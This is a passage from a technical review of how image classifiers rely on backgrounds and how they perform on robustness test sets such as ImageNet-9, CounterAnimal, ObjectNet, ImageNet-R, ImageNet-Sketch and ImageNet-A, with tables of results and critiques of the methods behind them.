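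Cropping the images helps show how much of this loss came from the background. When Beery and colleagues classified only a box around each animal, the error fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. This roughly halved the gap, from about 22 percentage points to 11.5, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. A box contains some ground around the animal and keeps the lighting and camera angle, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the remaining gap. The mix of species also varied by location, so a network that recognised the place could use it to guess the animal, much as the pneumonia detector used the hospital.

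The paper's best-known image, its opening figure, shows three photographs of cows with labels from ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside cow, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow". The figure illustrates reliance on the background but doesn't measure it, because three pictures can't give a failure rate and the service tags whole scenes, so "beach" is a correct answer.

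Later models have done better on this collection. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) reports accuracies from 71% to 83% for six versions of CLIP.

### Cutting objects out and swapping their backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, wanted to change the background and leave the object alone. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and called the result ImageNet-9. They then edited its pictures in four steps:

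1. Take the rectangular box that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around the object.
2. Use GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, to trace the object's outline inside the box.
3. Build a picture of the background alone by finding the largest strip outside the box and tiling it over the whole image.
4. Paste the cut-out object onto a background from another picture, which comes either from the same class or from a class chosen at random.

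They avoided filling the hole with a neural network, because it may have learned, for instance, that the missing part of a flower picture is usually an insect.

The background gap compares the two kinds of pasted picture:

$$\text{background gap} = \mathrm{acc}(\text{same-class background}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{random-class background}).$$

Both accuracies in the subtraction are measured on pasted pictures because pasting itself damages the image, for example by leaving rough edges around the object. Subtracting from accuracy on the untouched photographs would have counted this damage as an effect of the background. The table gives the results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on the images in the nine broad classes.

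| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random-class background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The two networks are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the one trained on nine classes depends on the background more than twice as much. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone reached 40% to 50% accuracy, even on unedited photographs, compared with 11% for random guessing. Part of that signal is the size of the object, which can be inferred from the missing region, since a network trained only on cut-out objects still classified 23% of the background pictures correctly.

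Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet network relied less on backgrounds. When they trained networks to separate 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points. Using sixteen times as many training images raised accuracy on every test set but left the gap almost unchanged. Training on pictures with random backgrounds was more effective. It raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points, though it lowered accuracy somewhat on the original photographs.

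They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. A single insect background made the network classify up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These are worst cases, since the search could try many backgrounds and needed only one to succeed. The usual effect of a mismatched background is closer to the gaps in the table.

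More accurate networks depended on backgrounds less in one sense. Among five networks pretrained on ImageNet, the least accurate (67.9%) had a gap of 13.6 points and the most accurate (80.0%) had a gap of 7.8. ResNet-50, in the middle, had the smallest gap. The better networks were also better at classifying backgrounds alone (20.6% against 15.7%). They had learned more about scenes but were misled by them less, so their higher ImageNet accuracy did not come mainly from the background.

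### When context is evidence

Using the background is sometimes reasonable. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use it too, especially when an object is blurred or distorted. Similarly, when the biologists who labelled the camera-trap pictures could not make out an animal, they looked at neighbouring frames in the same sequence.

A short calculation shows where the line falls. Let $o$ be the evidence from the object itself and $g$ the background, and suppose that the two are independent once the class is known. The odds of class $a$ against class $b$ are then

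$$\frac{P(a\mid o,g)}{P(b\mid o,g)} = \frac{P(o\mid a)}{P(o\mid b)}\cdot\frac{P(g\mid a)}{P(g\mid b)}\cdot\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}.$$

The background can be useful evidence when the object is ambiguous. If a pale shape is equally likely to be a polar bear or a light brown bear, and snow is 20 times as common behind polar bears (the numbers here are invented), then a snowy background makes "polar bear" about 95% likely. But if the photograph is sharp and the object alone favours "polar bear" by 1,000 to 1, a background that favours the brown bear by 20 to 1 should only cut the odds to 50 to 1, and the classifier should still answer "polar bear".

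The background can mislead a classifier in two ways. The link between an object and its usual background may not hold where people use the classifier, for example when a bear is in a zoo or a camera is moved to a new valley. The classifier may also give the background so much weight that it overrides a clearly visible object. Relying on the background is a shortcut in both cases. On ImageNet-9, accuracy drops by 6 to 14 percentage points when the background doesn't match the object. People can easily recognise most of these objects, so the drop suggests that classifiers give the background too much weight.

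### CounterAnimal and models trained on web images

Xiao and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet. Web-scale datasets, like the one used to train CLIP, show cows in more places, but they may also contain links between animals and scenes that ImageNet lacks. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual test sets could not reveal such links because researchers had designed those sets around the failures of ImageNet models. They built a test set called CounterAnimal to look for spurious links that CLIP had learned.

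"A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features" introduces CounterAnimal, a test set of animal photographs grouped by background. The researchers downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, removed the unclear ones by hand and labelled the rest by background, such as grass, water, sky or "human". They then measured the accuracy of one CLIP model, a small vision transformer trained on 400 million captioned images from the open LAION collection, for each animal on each background. They kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds, and called the background with the highest accuracy "easy" and the one with the lowest "hard". The test set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model correctly identifies polar bears in 97.6% of the photographs on snow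 but 70.9% of those on grass, and vultures in 87.8% of the photographs against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

The backgrounds were grouped only by the model's accuracy on them. Other accounts call the groups "common" and "uncommon", but no one counted how often each background occurs in the training data. For some animals, the groups match everyday expectations poorly. For example, the easy background for scorpions is indoors and the hard one is outdoors.

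The table shows some of the results. In the model names, B, L and bigG are sizes in increasing order, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

| Model | Training images | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to pick the groups | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
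| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Training on five times as many LAION images hardly changed the gap in accuracy between the easy and hard photographs. Larger models and more carefully filtered data reduced it. Wang and colleagues also found that the ImageNet models lost less accuracy on the hard photographs than CLIP models with similar accuracy on the easy ones. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet ViT-B/16 both score about 85% on the easy photographs, but the ImageNet model scores almost 5 points higher on the hard ones.

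They explained that, as in training with labels, any feature that helps CLIP match images to captions lowers its loss. For a simplified model with one object feature and one background feature, they proved that training on captions leads the model to use the background if it is prominent and nearly always goes with the caption. They also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each of nine object classes had its own background colour 80% of the time. Fine-tuning with captions gave no more robustness to new colours than ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the colour.

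The comparison with ImageNet models is weaker than it looks, partly because of how the groups were chosen. Picking the best and worst backgrounds by one model's measured accuracy exaggerates that model's gap, since some of the difference is due to chance. Wang and colleagues recognised this and left that model's architecture and training dataset out of their comparisons of scale. But the selection method is still more likely to pick photographs that are hard for CLIP than ones that are hard for ImageNet models. For beavers, a slightly different CLIP model trained on the same data was 9 points more accurate on the hard group than on the easy group. The gap also depends on the wording of the prompts. With OpenAI's set of prompts in place of "A photo of", the best CLIP model, trained on five billion filtered images, lost only 4.2 points, less than any ImageNet model in the table.

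The ImageNet models also lost 8 to 20 points, even though the backgrounds were not chosen to be hard for them. They may associate animals with some of the same scenes as CLIP does, or the photographs in the hard group may be harder to classify in general.

### The dispute over the cause

A photograph of a vulture in a tree differs from one of a vulture in the sky in more than the background. The perched bird has folded its wings, branches may hide part of it, and the viewing angle is different. ObjectNet has a similar problem because it varies rotation and viewpoint along with the background. In 2025, two groups tested how much of the gap is due to the background alone.

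In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) removed the background. They used a segmentation model, which outlines every object in a picture, to make masks. They then painted everything outside a mask grey, cropped the picture to the object and gave the result to CLIP. For two large CLIP models, gaps of about 10 and 6 points remained between the easy and hard groups of animal photographs. Wang and colleagues had measured gaps of 9 to 18 points for models of that class with the backgrounds in place, so much of the gap seems to come from how the animals themselves appear in the photographs. The method works where the background is the problem. On Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water scenes, and on the random-background pictures of ImageNet-9, masking brought accuracy close to 100%, although the best results relied on the true label to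 choose the right mask.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined which parts of each image a CLIP ViT-B/16 used. Their method groups image patches into clusters of similar content, blocks the model from using one cluster at a time, and records how far the match between image and label drops, which gives a map of the regions that mattered. They counted an error as background-driven if the map for the wrong answer overlapped mostly with the background. They then asked GPT-4o whether the wrong class and the right one look alike.

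The model got 32.1% of the easy photographs wrong and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or about 2% of all easy photographs and 3% of all hard ones. They can account for little more than one point of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Across both groups, 60% of errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah" even though the map highlighted the cat. Some correct answers did depend on the scene. For example, the model recognised a water ouzel, a small diving bird, from the water around it.

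The maps probably undercount the influence of the background, however. A scene can tip a close decision between two similar kinds of cat even when most of the evidence for either answer comes from the cat, and the method would count that error as fine-grained confusion. The researchers' second experiment suggests that this happens. They built COVAR, a test set in which an image-editing model places objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings. CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 24 points less accurate on these pictures than on the originals, with no loss for some classes and a loss of more than 50 points for others. The method classified only 15.6% of the mistakes as background-driven, or about 7% of the pictures, which is far too few to explain the drop.

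Editing could also have changed the objects, but human raters in the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026) gave the edited pictures 4.86 out of 5 for preserving them. Making the object smaller or changing the viewpoint then lowered accuracy by roughly a further 20 to 30 points. The share of background-driven errors about doubled with smaller objects, as one would expect if a model relies more on the background when the object provides less information.

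Despite the dispute, *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust what a model represents, still presents the drop on CounterAnimal as a sign that CLIP relies partly on the background.

### The same object on different backgrounds

Experiments that keep the object fixed avoid most of these difficulties and show that the background matters for CLIP as well. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water.

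*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) adds random noise only to the background regions that a class is known to depend on. For loggerhead turtles, one of its most striking cases, the noise cut accuracy from 97% to 23% for a ResNet-50, from 85% to 31% for CLIP ViT-B/32, and from 77% to 46% for an ordinary ViT-B/32. These drops overstate reliance on the background because noise is itself disruptive, and one class is weak evidence about the average. Reliance varies greatly by class. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images with and without the usual spurious cues and found that the models tended to have large accuracy gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

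The most thorough experiment dates from November 2026. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the choice between matching and mismatched backgrounds with a scale. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights, $u_i$, for each class $i$, and classes that look alike to the network have similar lists. The distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|},$$

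which the researchers averaged over ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale. They pasted cut-out objects from 918 classes onto 260 ImageNet backgrounds whose own objects they had removed, making 953,862 pictures. For each background they ranked the classes by distance from the one that had originally been there.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models, by 9 to 19 points between the nearest 25 classes and the farthest 25. The average drop was 14.5 points, of which about 10 remained after the researchers allowed for the size and position of the objects and the difficulty of individual backgrounds and cut-outs. The only CLIP model tested, a ViT-B/16, followed the same trend, but the experiment can't show whether the largest models are less affected. Backgrounds alone gave 13.3% accuracy on average across six representative models, compared with 0.1% for guessing among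 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, as expected if backgrounds provide useful context.

The decline is an average. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy instead tended to rise with distance. This was more common in scenes with roads, rooms and other human surroundings than in nature. The result also depends on how one measures distance. When Bersch and colleagues measured it with WordNet's tree of word meanings, accuracy fell and then rose again. The steady decline appears only when the scale reflects how classifiers tell classes apart, though it persisted when the researchers rebuilt the scale from networks trained without labels.

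They also looked inside a vision transformer to find where the object's class loses out. In some errors, the network had detected the object but given it too little weight. Many patches already favoured the object's true class, which was among the top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that compared the two leading classes, partly by how tightly their supporting patches clustered, raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures used to tune it.

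## Test sets on which ImageNet classifiers failed: ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A

Edited pictures let researchers change little besides the background, but many of them show scenes no camera would have recorded. Four ImageNet variants avoid this problem by using only unedited images. ObjectNet holds photographs that people staged in their own homes, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch hold artworks and drawings, and ImageNet-A holds ordinary photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks trained on ImageNet did badly on all four. Researchers collected each set differently, so a low score means something different on each.

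### Staged photographs in ObjectNet

People chose to share most of the photographs on the web, so chairs in them usually stand upright and teapots sit on tables. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* by paying Mechanical Turk workers to photograph household objects at home. Following a practice from experimental science, they randomly assigned each picture one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations of the object, so that a classifier could not rely on the usual link between an object and its setting.

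The worker chose an object from a list of ten, each described in a few words. The list almost never included pictures, because an example might have steered the worker towards a typical specimen. The worker's phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation of the box turning into the required pose. The worker carried the object to the assigned room, posed it, and lined it up with the box, which now appeared over the camera image. Workers could match the pose to within about 20 degrees.

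Barbu and colleagues began with 420 common household objects and dropped those that were rare, hard to move, unsafe, private or confusing, which left 313 classes. They collected 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. The most common fault, found in 23% of images, was that the worker had photographed a screen showing the object. Another large group of images came from workplaces where many Mechanical Turk workers shared the same rooms. The checkers rejected only clear violations, because a stricter check might have removed the images that people find hard.

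ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its images to adjust a model's weights. Each image has a one-pixel red border so that researchers can search the web for copies and check whether a training set contains them.

### The drop and its explanation

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5 (2018). On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap did not close. In a preliminary test, seven people got about 95% of the images right. The images they consistently got wrong showed either an unusual specimen or an object seen from a viewpoint that hid its form.

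The researchers attributed the drop to their three controls. As evidence, they measured a ResNet-152's accuracy for each class in each room, viewpoint and rotation, ranked the settings from best to worst within each class, and averaged over the classes. The best and worst settings differed by about 15 points for rooms, 15 for viewpoints and 20 for rotations. When they counted only the better settings, accuracy returned most of the way to its ImageNet level.

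This ranking exaggerates the effect of the controls. Sorting settings by measured accuracy produces a gap even when the settings make no difference, the same selection effect that inflated the CounterAnimal gap. A shared class has about 164 images, or 41 per room. The ResNet-152 got 29% of the shared classes' images right, and at that accuracy the standard error for one room is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29\times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.07.$$

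The best of four such estimates exceeds the worst by about two standard errors on average, so chance alone would produce a spread of up to 15 points between rooms and about 10 points between viewpoints. Both figures are slightly high because accuracy varies between classes. A network unaffected by the room could therefore have shown nearly the whole reported spread. Even a real spread would overstate the accuracy lost to random assignment, which is the difference between the best setting and the average one.

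Viewpoint probably does matter, but this breakdown is weaker evidence for that than COVAR's edited pictures, on which CLIP's accuracy fell considerably when the viewpoint changed.

For their second argument, Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their licence and retrained the last layer of the ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet images. If the drop came from incidental properties of the pictures, such as phone cameras or indoor lighting, this small amount of training should have removed it.

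| Images per class used for retraining | Shared classes (113) | All classes (313) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

An earlier survey of 11 other datasets found that training on eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points. On ObjectNet, the gain was only 10 points for the shared classes, and the researchers concluded that ObjectNet's controls made it difficult.

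The comparison with the survey is loose. The survey's baseline appears to be a classifier that had seen one image per class of a new task, so it had a lot of room to improve, while the ResNet-152 had already trained on about 1,300 photographs of each shared class. Retraining the last layer also only reweights features the network already has. The test makes a simple mismatch of cameras or label definitions unlikely as the main cause, but it does not distinguish unusual poses from other problems that reweighting would not fix, such as several objects in one picture.

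### Borji's reanalysis

The main objection to ObjectNet was that many of its pictures contain several objects. Borji (2020) wrote in *ObjectNet Dataset* that ImageNet photographs often show a single object from close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show a cluttered scene. A classifier that answers "desk" for a picture labelled "lamp" may have recognised the desk correctly. Top-5 accuracy only partly solves this, as Borji (2021) later pointed out in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, because all five answers may name other things in the picture. Barbu and colleagues had described their images differently, with the object near the centre, rarely hidden, and often in front of an uncluttered background. Borji acknowledged that he had not counted the objects.

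Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box. In his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on whole images, and accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. However, his scores for whole images were lower than those in the original paper, possibly because he did not use test-time augmentation (averaging a network's answers over several altered copies of each image). Measured against the original scores, the boxes recovered 10 to 15 points of the 40-to-45-point loss. At best, adding a gain of 30 points to the original scores would still leave a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet, so Borji agreed with Barbu and colleagues that ObjectNet is much harder.

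Cropping to a box removes the other objects and most of the room, and it makes the object larger when the network resizes the crop. Because ObjectNet controlled for the room, Borji's gain includes some of the effect that the test set was meant to measure. Which score matters depends on the use. The full-image score is more relevant to a person photographing a banana on a crowded worktop, and the score for boxes is more relevant in a system where another program has already found and cropped each object.

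Borji also found labelling errors and objects that people could hardly recognise, including a tennis racket and a shovel. Some pet food containers were identifiable only from the writing on them, and in many images a hand covered part of the object. In his 2021 analysis, images that were easy or hard for networks tended to be easy or hard for people too. This is consistent with the 95% human figure, because the seven people said which objects were present in a scene rather than giving one label for a single object out of context. Taori and colleagues accepted that ObjectNet might have label problems but kept it in their tests because a substantial drop in accuracy remained after Borji's corrections.

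### Framing

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from image preprocessing. The standard procedure shrinks an image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224-pixel square. This suits ImageNet because, as *Corner Cases* (2025) notes, people tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame. Phone photographs are long and narrow, and the object may fill much less of the central square.

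Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, measured how much framing affects classification. They resized each image to 36 sizes and cropped a square at nine positions. For each position, they counted an image as solvable if the network classified it correctly at any of the sizes that proved useful. The central position was always best. For a ResNet-50, it beat the worst position by only 1 to 5 points on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but by about 23 points on ObjectNet and 25 on ImageNet-A.

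Zooming in on the centre raised the accuracy of all the ImageNet-trained networks on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. It did not help CLIP, which was more accurate with some background in view. Taesiri and colleagues warned that a network could improve on these two sets by learning to look at the centre, without getting better at recognising objects in unusual poses or forms.

Such details also make scores from different groups hard to compare. Taesiri and colleagues measured 36% accuracy on ObjectNet for a ResNet-50, while Barbu and colleagues had measured 29% for the deeper ResNet-152.

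### Drawings and other renditions

ObjectNet changes how objects are placed but not their surface appearance. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R mainly change surface appearance, using kinds of pictures that the ImageNet organisers had excluded.

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch, released in 2019, by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names and restricting the results to black and white. They took 100 images per class and deleted by hand those that were irrelevant or showed a similar class. Where fewer than 50 remained, they made up the shortfall with flipped and rotated copies.

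For ImageNet-R, the researchers mostly searched Flickr for a class name combined with a word such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" or "toy". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the correct images, and graduate students checked them. *The Many Faces of Robustness* limits the set to 200 classes because renditions of some objects, such as strawberries, are easier to find than renditions of others, such as radiators, and because some classes are too hard to tell apart in renditions. For example, nobody could reliably distinguish a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. The set also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, without the mirrored copies. Partly because of this overlap, a model that does well on one of the two sets will tend to do well on the other.

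On ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 was 36.1% accurate, compared with 92.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. This 56-point drop is larger than the one on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, AlexNet scored 12.0% in the original tests, and Taesiri and colleagues later measured 22.9% for a ResNet-50.

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to test a training method meant to reduce reliance on local cues. They attached a small classifier to an early layer of AlexNet to predict the label from each image patch separately. They then trained the network to classify whole images while making the patch classifier fail, reasoning that a network whose patches reveal little about the label has to combine information from across the image. Accuracy on the sketches rose only from 12.0% to 13.1%, but some individual corrections fit this reasoning well. For example, the original AlexNet labelled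 an Afghan hound a mop, presumably because of its fur, and the retrained network labelled it correctly.

Altering the texture of the training images worked better. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) describes passing training images through filters with random weights, which changes colours and fine patterns but largely keeps outlines. This raised AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 10.3% to 18.1%, and an AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 17.6%.

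On ImageNet-R, the most useful changes also altered the appearance of the training images. Style transfer raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.1% to 41.5%, and AugMix, which combines simple operations such as shifting an image and reducing its number of colours, raised it to 41.1%. *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced DeepAugment, which distorts each training photograph but leaves it recognisable. It does this by passing the photograph through a network built to compress or enlarge images, after randomly zeroing, negating or otherwise altering some of the network's weights and activations. DeepAugment raised accuracy to 42.2%, or 46.8% when combined with AugMix, with almost no loss on ordinary photographs. The much deeper ResNet-152 reached 41.3% without changes to the images.

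The paper presents these gains as support for the claim that networks rely on texture, since the methods often distort texture. But Mummadi and colleagues traced similar gains on corrupted photographs to greater variety in the training images, and the original comparison on ImageNet-R did not distinguish between the two explanations.

The gains were also specific to this kind of change. In the same paper, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of North American shopfronts had an error rate of 27% on shopfronts in North America and 57% on those in France. Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment each changed the French error rate by less than three percentage points.

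The largest gain on ImageNet-R came from pretraining on a billion Instagram images, but Instagram contains many artworks, so the network may already have seen drawings.

### ImageNet-A and adversarial filtering

Hendrycks and colleagues started from the networks' mistakes. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are far enough apart for a confusion between them to be a serious error, and collected images by their user labels from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They then filtered the images in three steps:

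1. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each image. The researchers deleted the image if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%.
2. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled "lynx", to appear at most 15 times.
3. They selected clear images of a single class by hand.

For dragonflies, this process reduced 81,413 images to 8,925, then to 1,452, and finally to 80. The technique is called adversarial filtering because it selects unaltered images that a particular model misclassifies.

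Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A images correctly. A ResNet-50 they trained from scratch got 2.2%, whereas ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The errors suggested that networks used many shortcuts, such as associating snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. The predicted class for a swimming alligator changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel" in neighbouring frames.

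### Why later models improved quickly on ImageNet-A

By construction, the filtering network scores close to zero on its own filtered set, however easy the images may be for other networks. Let $f$ be the filtering network and $g$ any other, and write $\mathrm{acc}$ for accuracy on the images before filtering. The score of $g$ on the filtered set is the share of $f$'s mistakes that $g$ gets right. Since the two networks cannot both be right more often than $f$ is,

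$$P(g\text{ right}\mid f\text{ wrong}) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{acc}(g)-\mathrm{acc}(f)}{1-\mathrm{acc}(f)}.$$

If $f$ is right on 90% of the images, the denominator is 0.1, and every point by which $g$ beats $f$ guarantees at least ten points on the filtered set. If $g$ gets 92%, it scores at least 20% on the filtered set, where $f$ scores 0%. The real set doesn't fit this calculation exactly, because its images came from other websites and the 15% rule removed images that $f$ nearly got right. Taori and colleagues still found a similar rate. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra point on ImageNet went with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 stayed near chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes, so the trend bends at the accuracy of the filtering network.

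The inequality gives only a minimum, so a network that is no more accurate than $f$ can still score above zero if it makes different mistakes. On ImageNet-A, Taesiri and colleagues measured an accuracy of 1.8% for AlexNet and 0.2% for a standard ResNet-50, although AlexNet was almost 20 points less accurate on ImageNet.

ImageNet-A is therefore a poor measure of general difficulty. Its images were selected because ResNet-50 got them wrong, so a new network can score higher by being better or by making different mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture was a more promising path than data augmentation or ten times as much labelled data. For instance, replacing parts of ResNet-50 with a newer design, Res2Net, raised accuracy to 14.6%, while pretraining ResNet-50 on 14 million images raised it to 11.4%. But a network with a different architecture is likely to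 make different mistakes from ResNet-50 whether or not it is more robust, so these scores cannot show which path is better.

Taori and colleagues cite Swag as a precedent in language processing. Swag is a test of common-sense inference that its makers had filtered in a similar way. When it was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

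Very different networks shared many of ResNet-50's failures on ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, had an accuracy of about 2%. The vision transformer DeiT reached 19.0% in a small version and 28.2% in a larger one, still far below the estimated human accuracy of 90%. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A left its accuracy on the remaining images below 2%, possibly because the limit on repeated confusions had removed any common pattern it could have learned from.

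### Clutter and small objects in ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested several reasons for the failures, including hidden objects, unusual scenes and reliance on colour and texture. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* emphasises the surroundings more. Objects in ImageNet-A are often smaller than those in ImageNet, with more cluttered scenes and less typical backgrounds, such as a stingray lying on the shore. The researchers mapped the regions that drove a network's answers on 100 of the images. In about 70% of the errors, the highlighted region did not overlap the object.

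They then had volunteers crop 7,373 of the 7,500 images to the object, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.2%. Cropping also enlarged the object, so they tested the crops again with the object at approximately its original size, and accuracy was 16.9%. By this estimate, removing the surroundings accounts for about 17 points of the gain and enlarging the object for about 8.

Since ResNet-50 starts at zero, any change to the images can only raise its score, so some of its gain may be a by-product of the filter. But networks that the filter had not targeted also gained. ResNeXt-101 rose from 5.9% to 34.8%, and EfficientNet-B7 from 38.1% to 49.3%.

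While cropping, the volunteers removed 127 images that showed several classes or that they could not recognise even knowing the label, such as an "ambulance" picture with no ambulance in it. The researchers also made a smaller set of 3,286 images with less background, from which they again removed everything that ResNet-50 could classify. Two trained people correctly classified 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample from this set, and the best network correctly classified 49.6% of the whole set. People were still far ahead on these images, but by less than the original estimate of 90% suggests.

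### What each set isolates

Each of the four sets changes several image properties, some much more than others. ObjectNet varies pose, viewpoint and room but keeps real surfaces and colours. ImageNet-Sketch removes colour and most texture but keeps the outline. ImageNet-R replaces objects' real surfaces with many others, from embroidery to plastic, and sometimes distorts their shape, as in cartoons. The images in ImageNet-A share no visual property, because researchers chose them based on a network's predictions.

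Different training changes helped on different test sets. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A for the same ResNet-50 variants.

| Variant | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 2.2% |
| Style transfer | 41.5% | 2.0% |
| AugMix | 41.1% | 3.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| Adversarial training | 31.4% | 1.7% |
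| Added self-attention, which links distant parts of the image | 36.8% | 6.9% |
| Pretraining on 14 million labelled images | 37.2% | 11.4% |
| Deeper network (ResNet-152) | 41.3% | 6.1% |

Varying the appearance of the training images helped on ImageNet-R but hardly at all on ImageNet-A. Pretraining and self-attention helped on ImageNet-A but hardly at all on ImageNet-R. Only the deeper network made a clear difference on both sets. This suggests that the two sets don't measure one general kind of robustness, since a method that helped on one would then usually help on the other.

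Comparing architectures leads to the same conclusion. Taesiri and colleagues ran the same networks on all four sets with standard image preprocessing. The ImageNet column covers all 1,000 classes, so it can't be used to calculate the exact drop on the three sets with fewer classes.

| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 14.2% | 21.1% | 10.1% | 1.8% |
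| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 28.3% | 27.0% | 16.8% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 27.6% | 32.1% | 19.4% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 30.9% | 41.3% | 26.8% | 9.6% |

ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 have the same accuracy on ImageNet. The transformer is better on drawings and other renditions, by about 4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 6 on ImageNet-R, which fits the higher shape bias of vision transformers. It is also 9 points better on ImageNet-A, whose images were selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them. It is 5 points worse on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects.

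## Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

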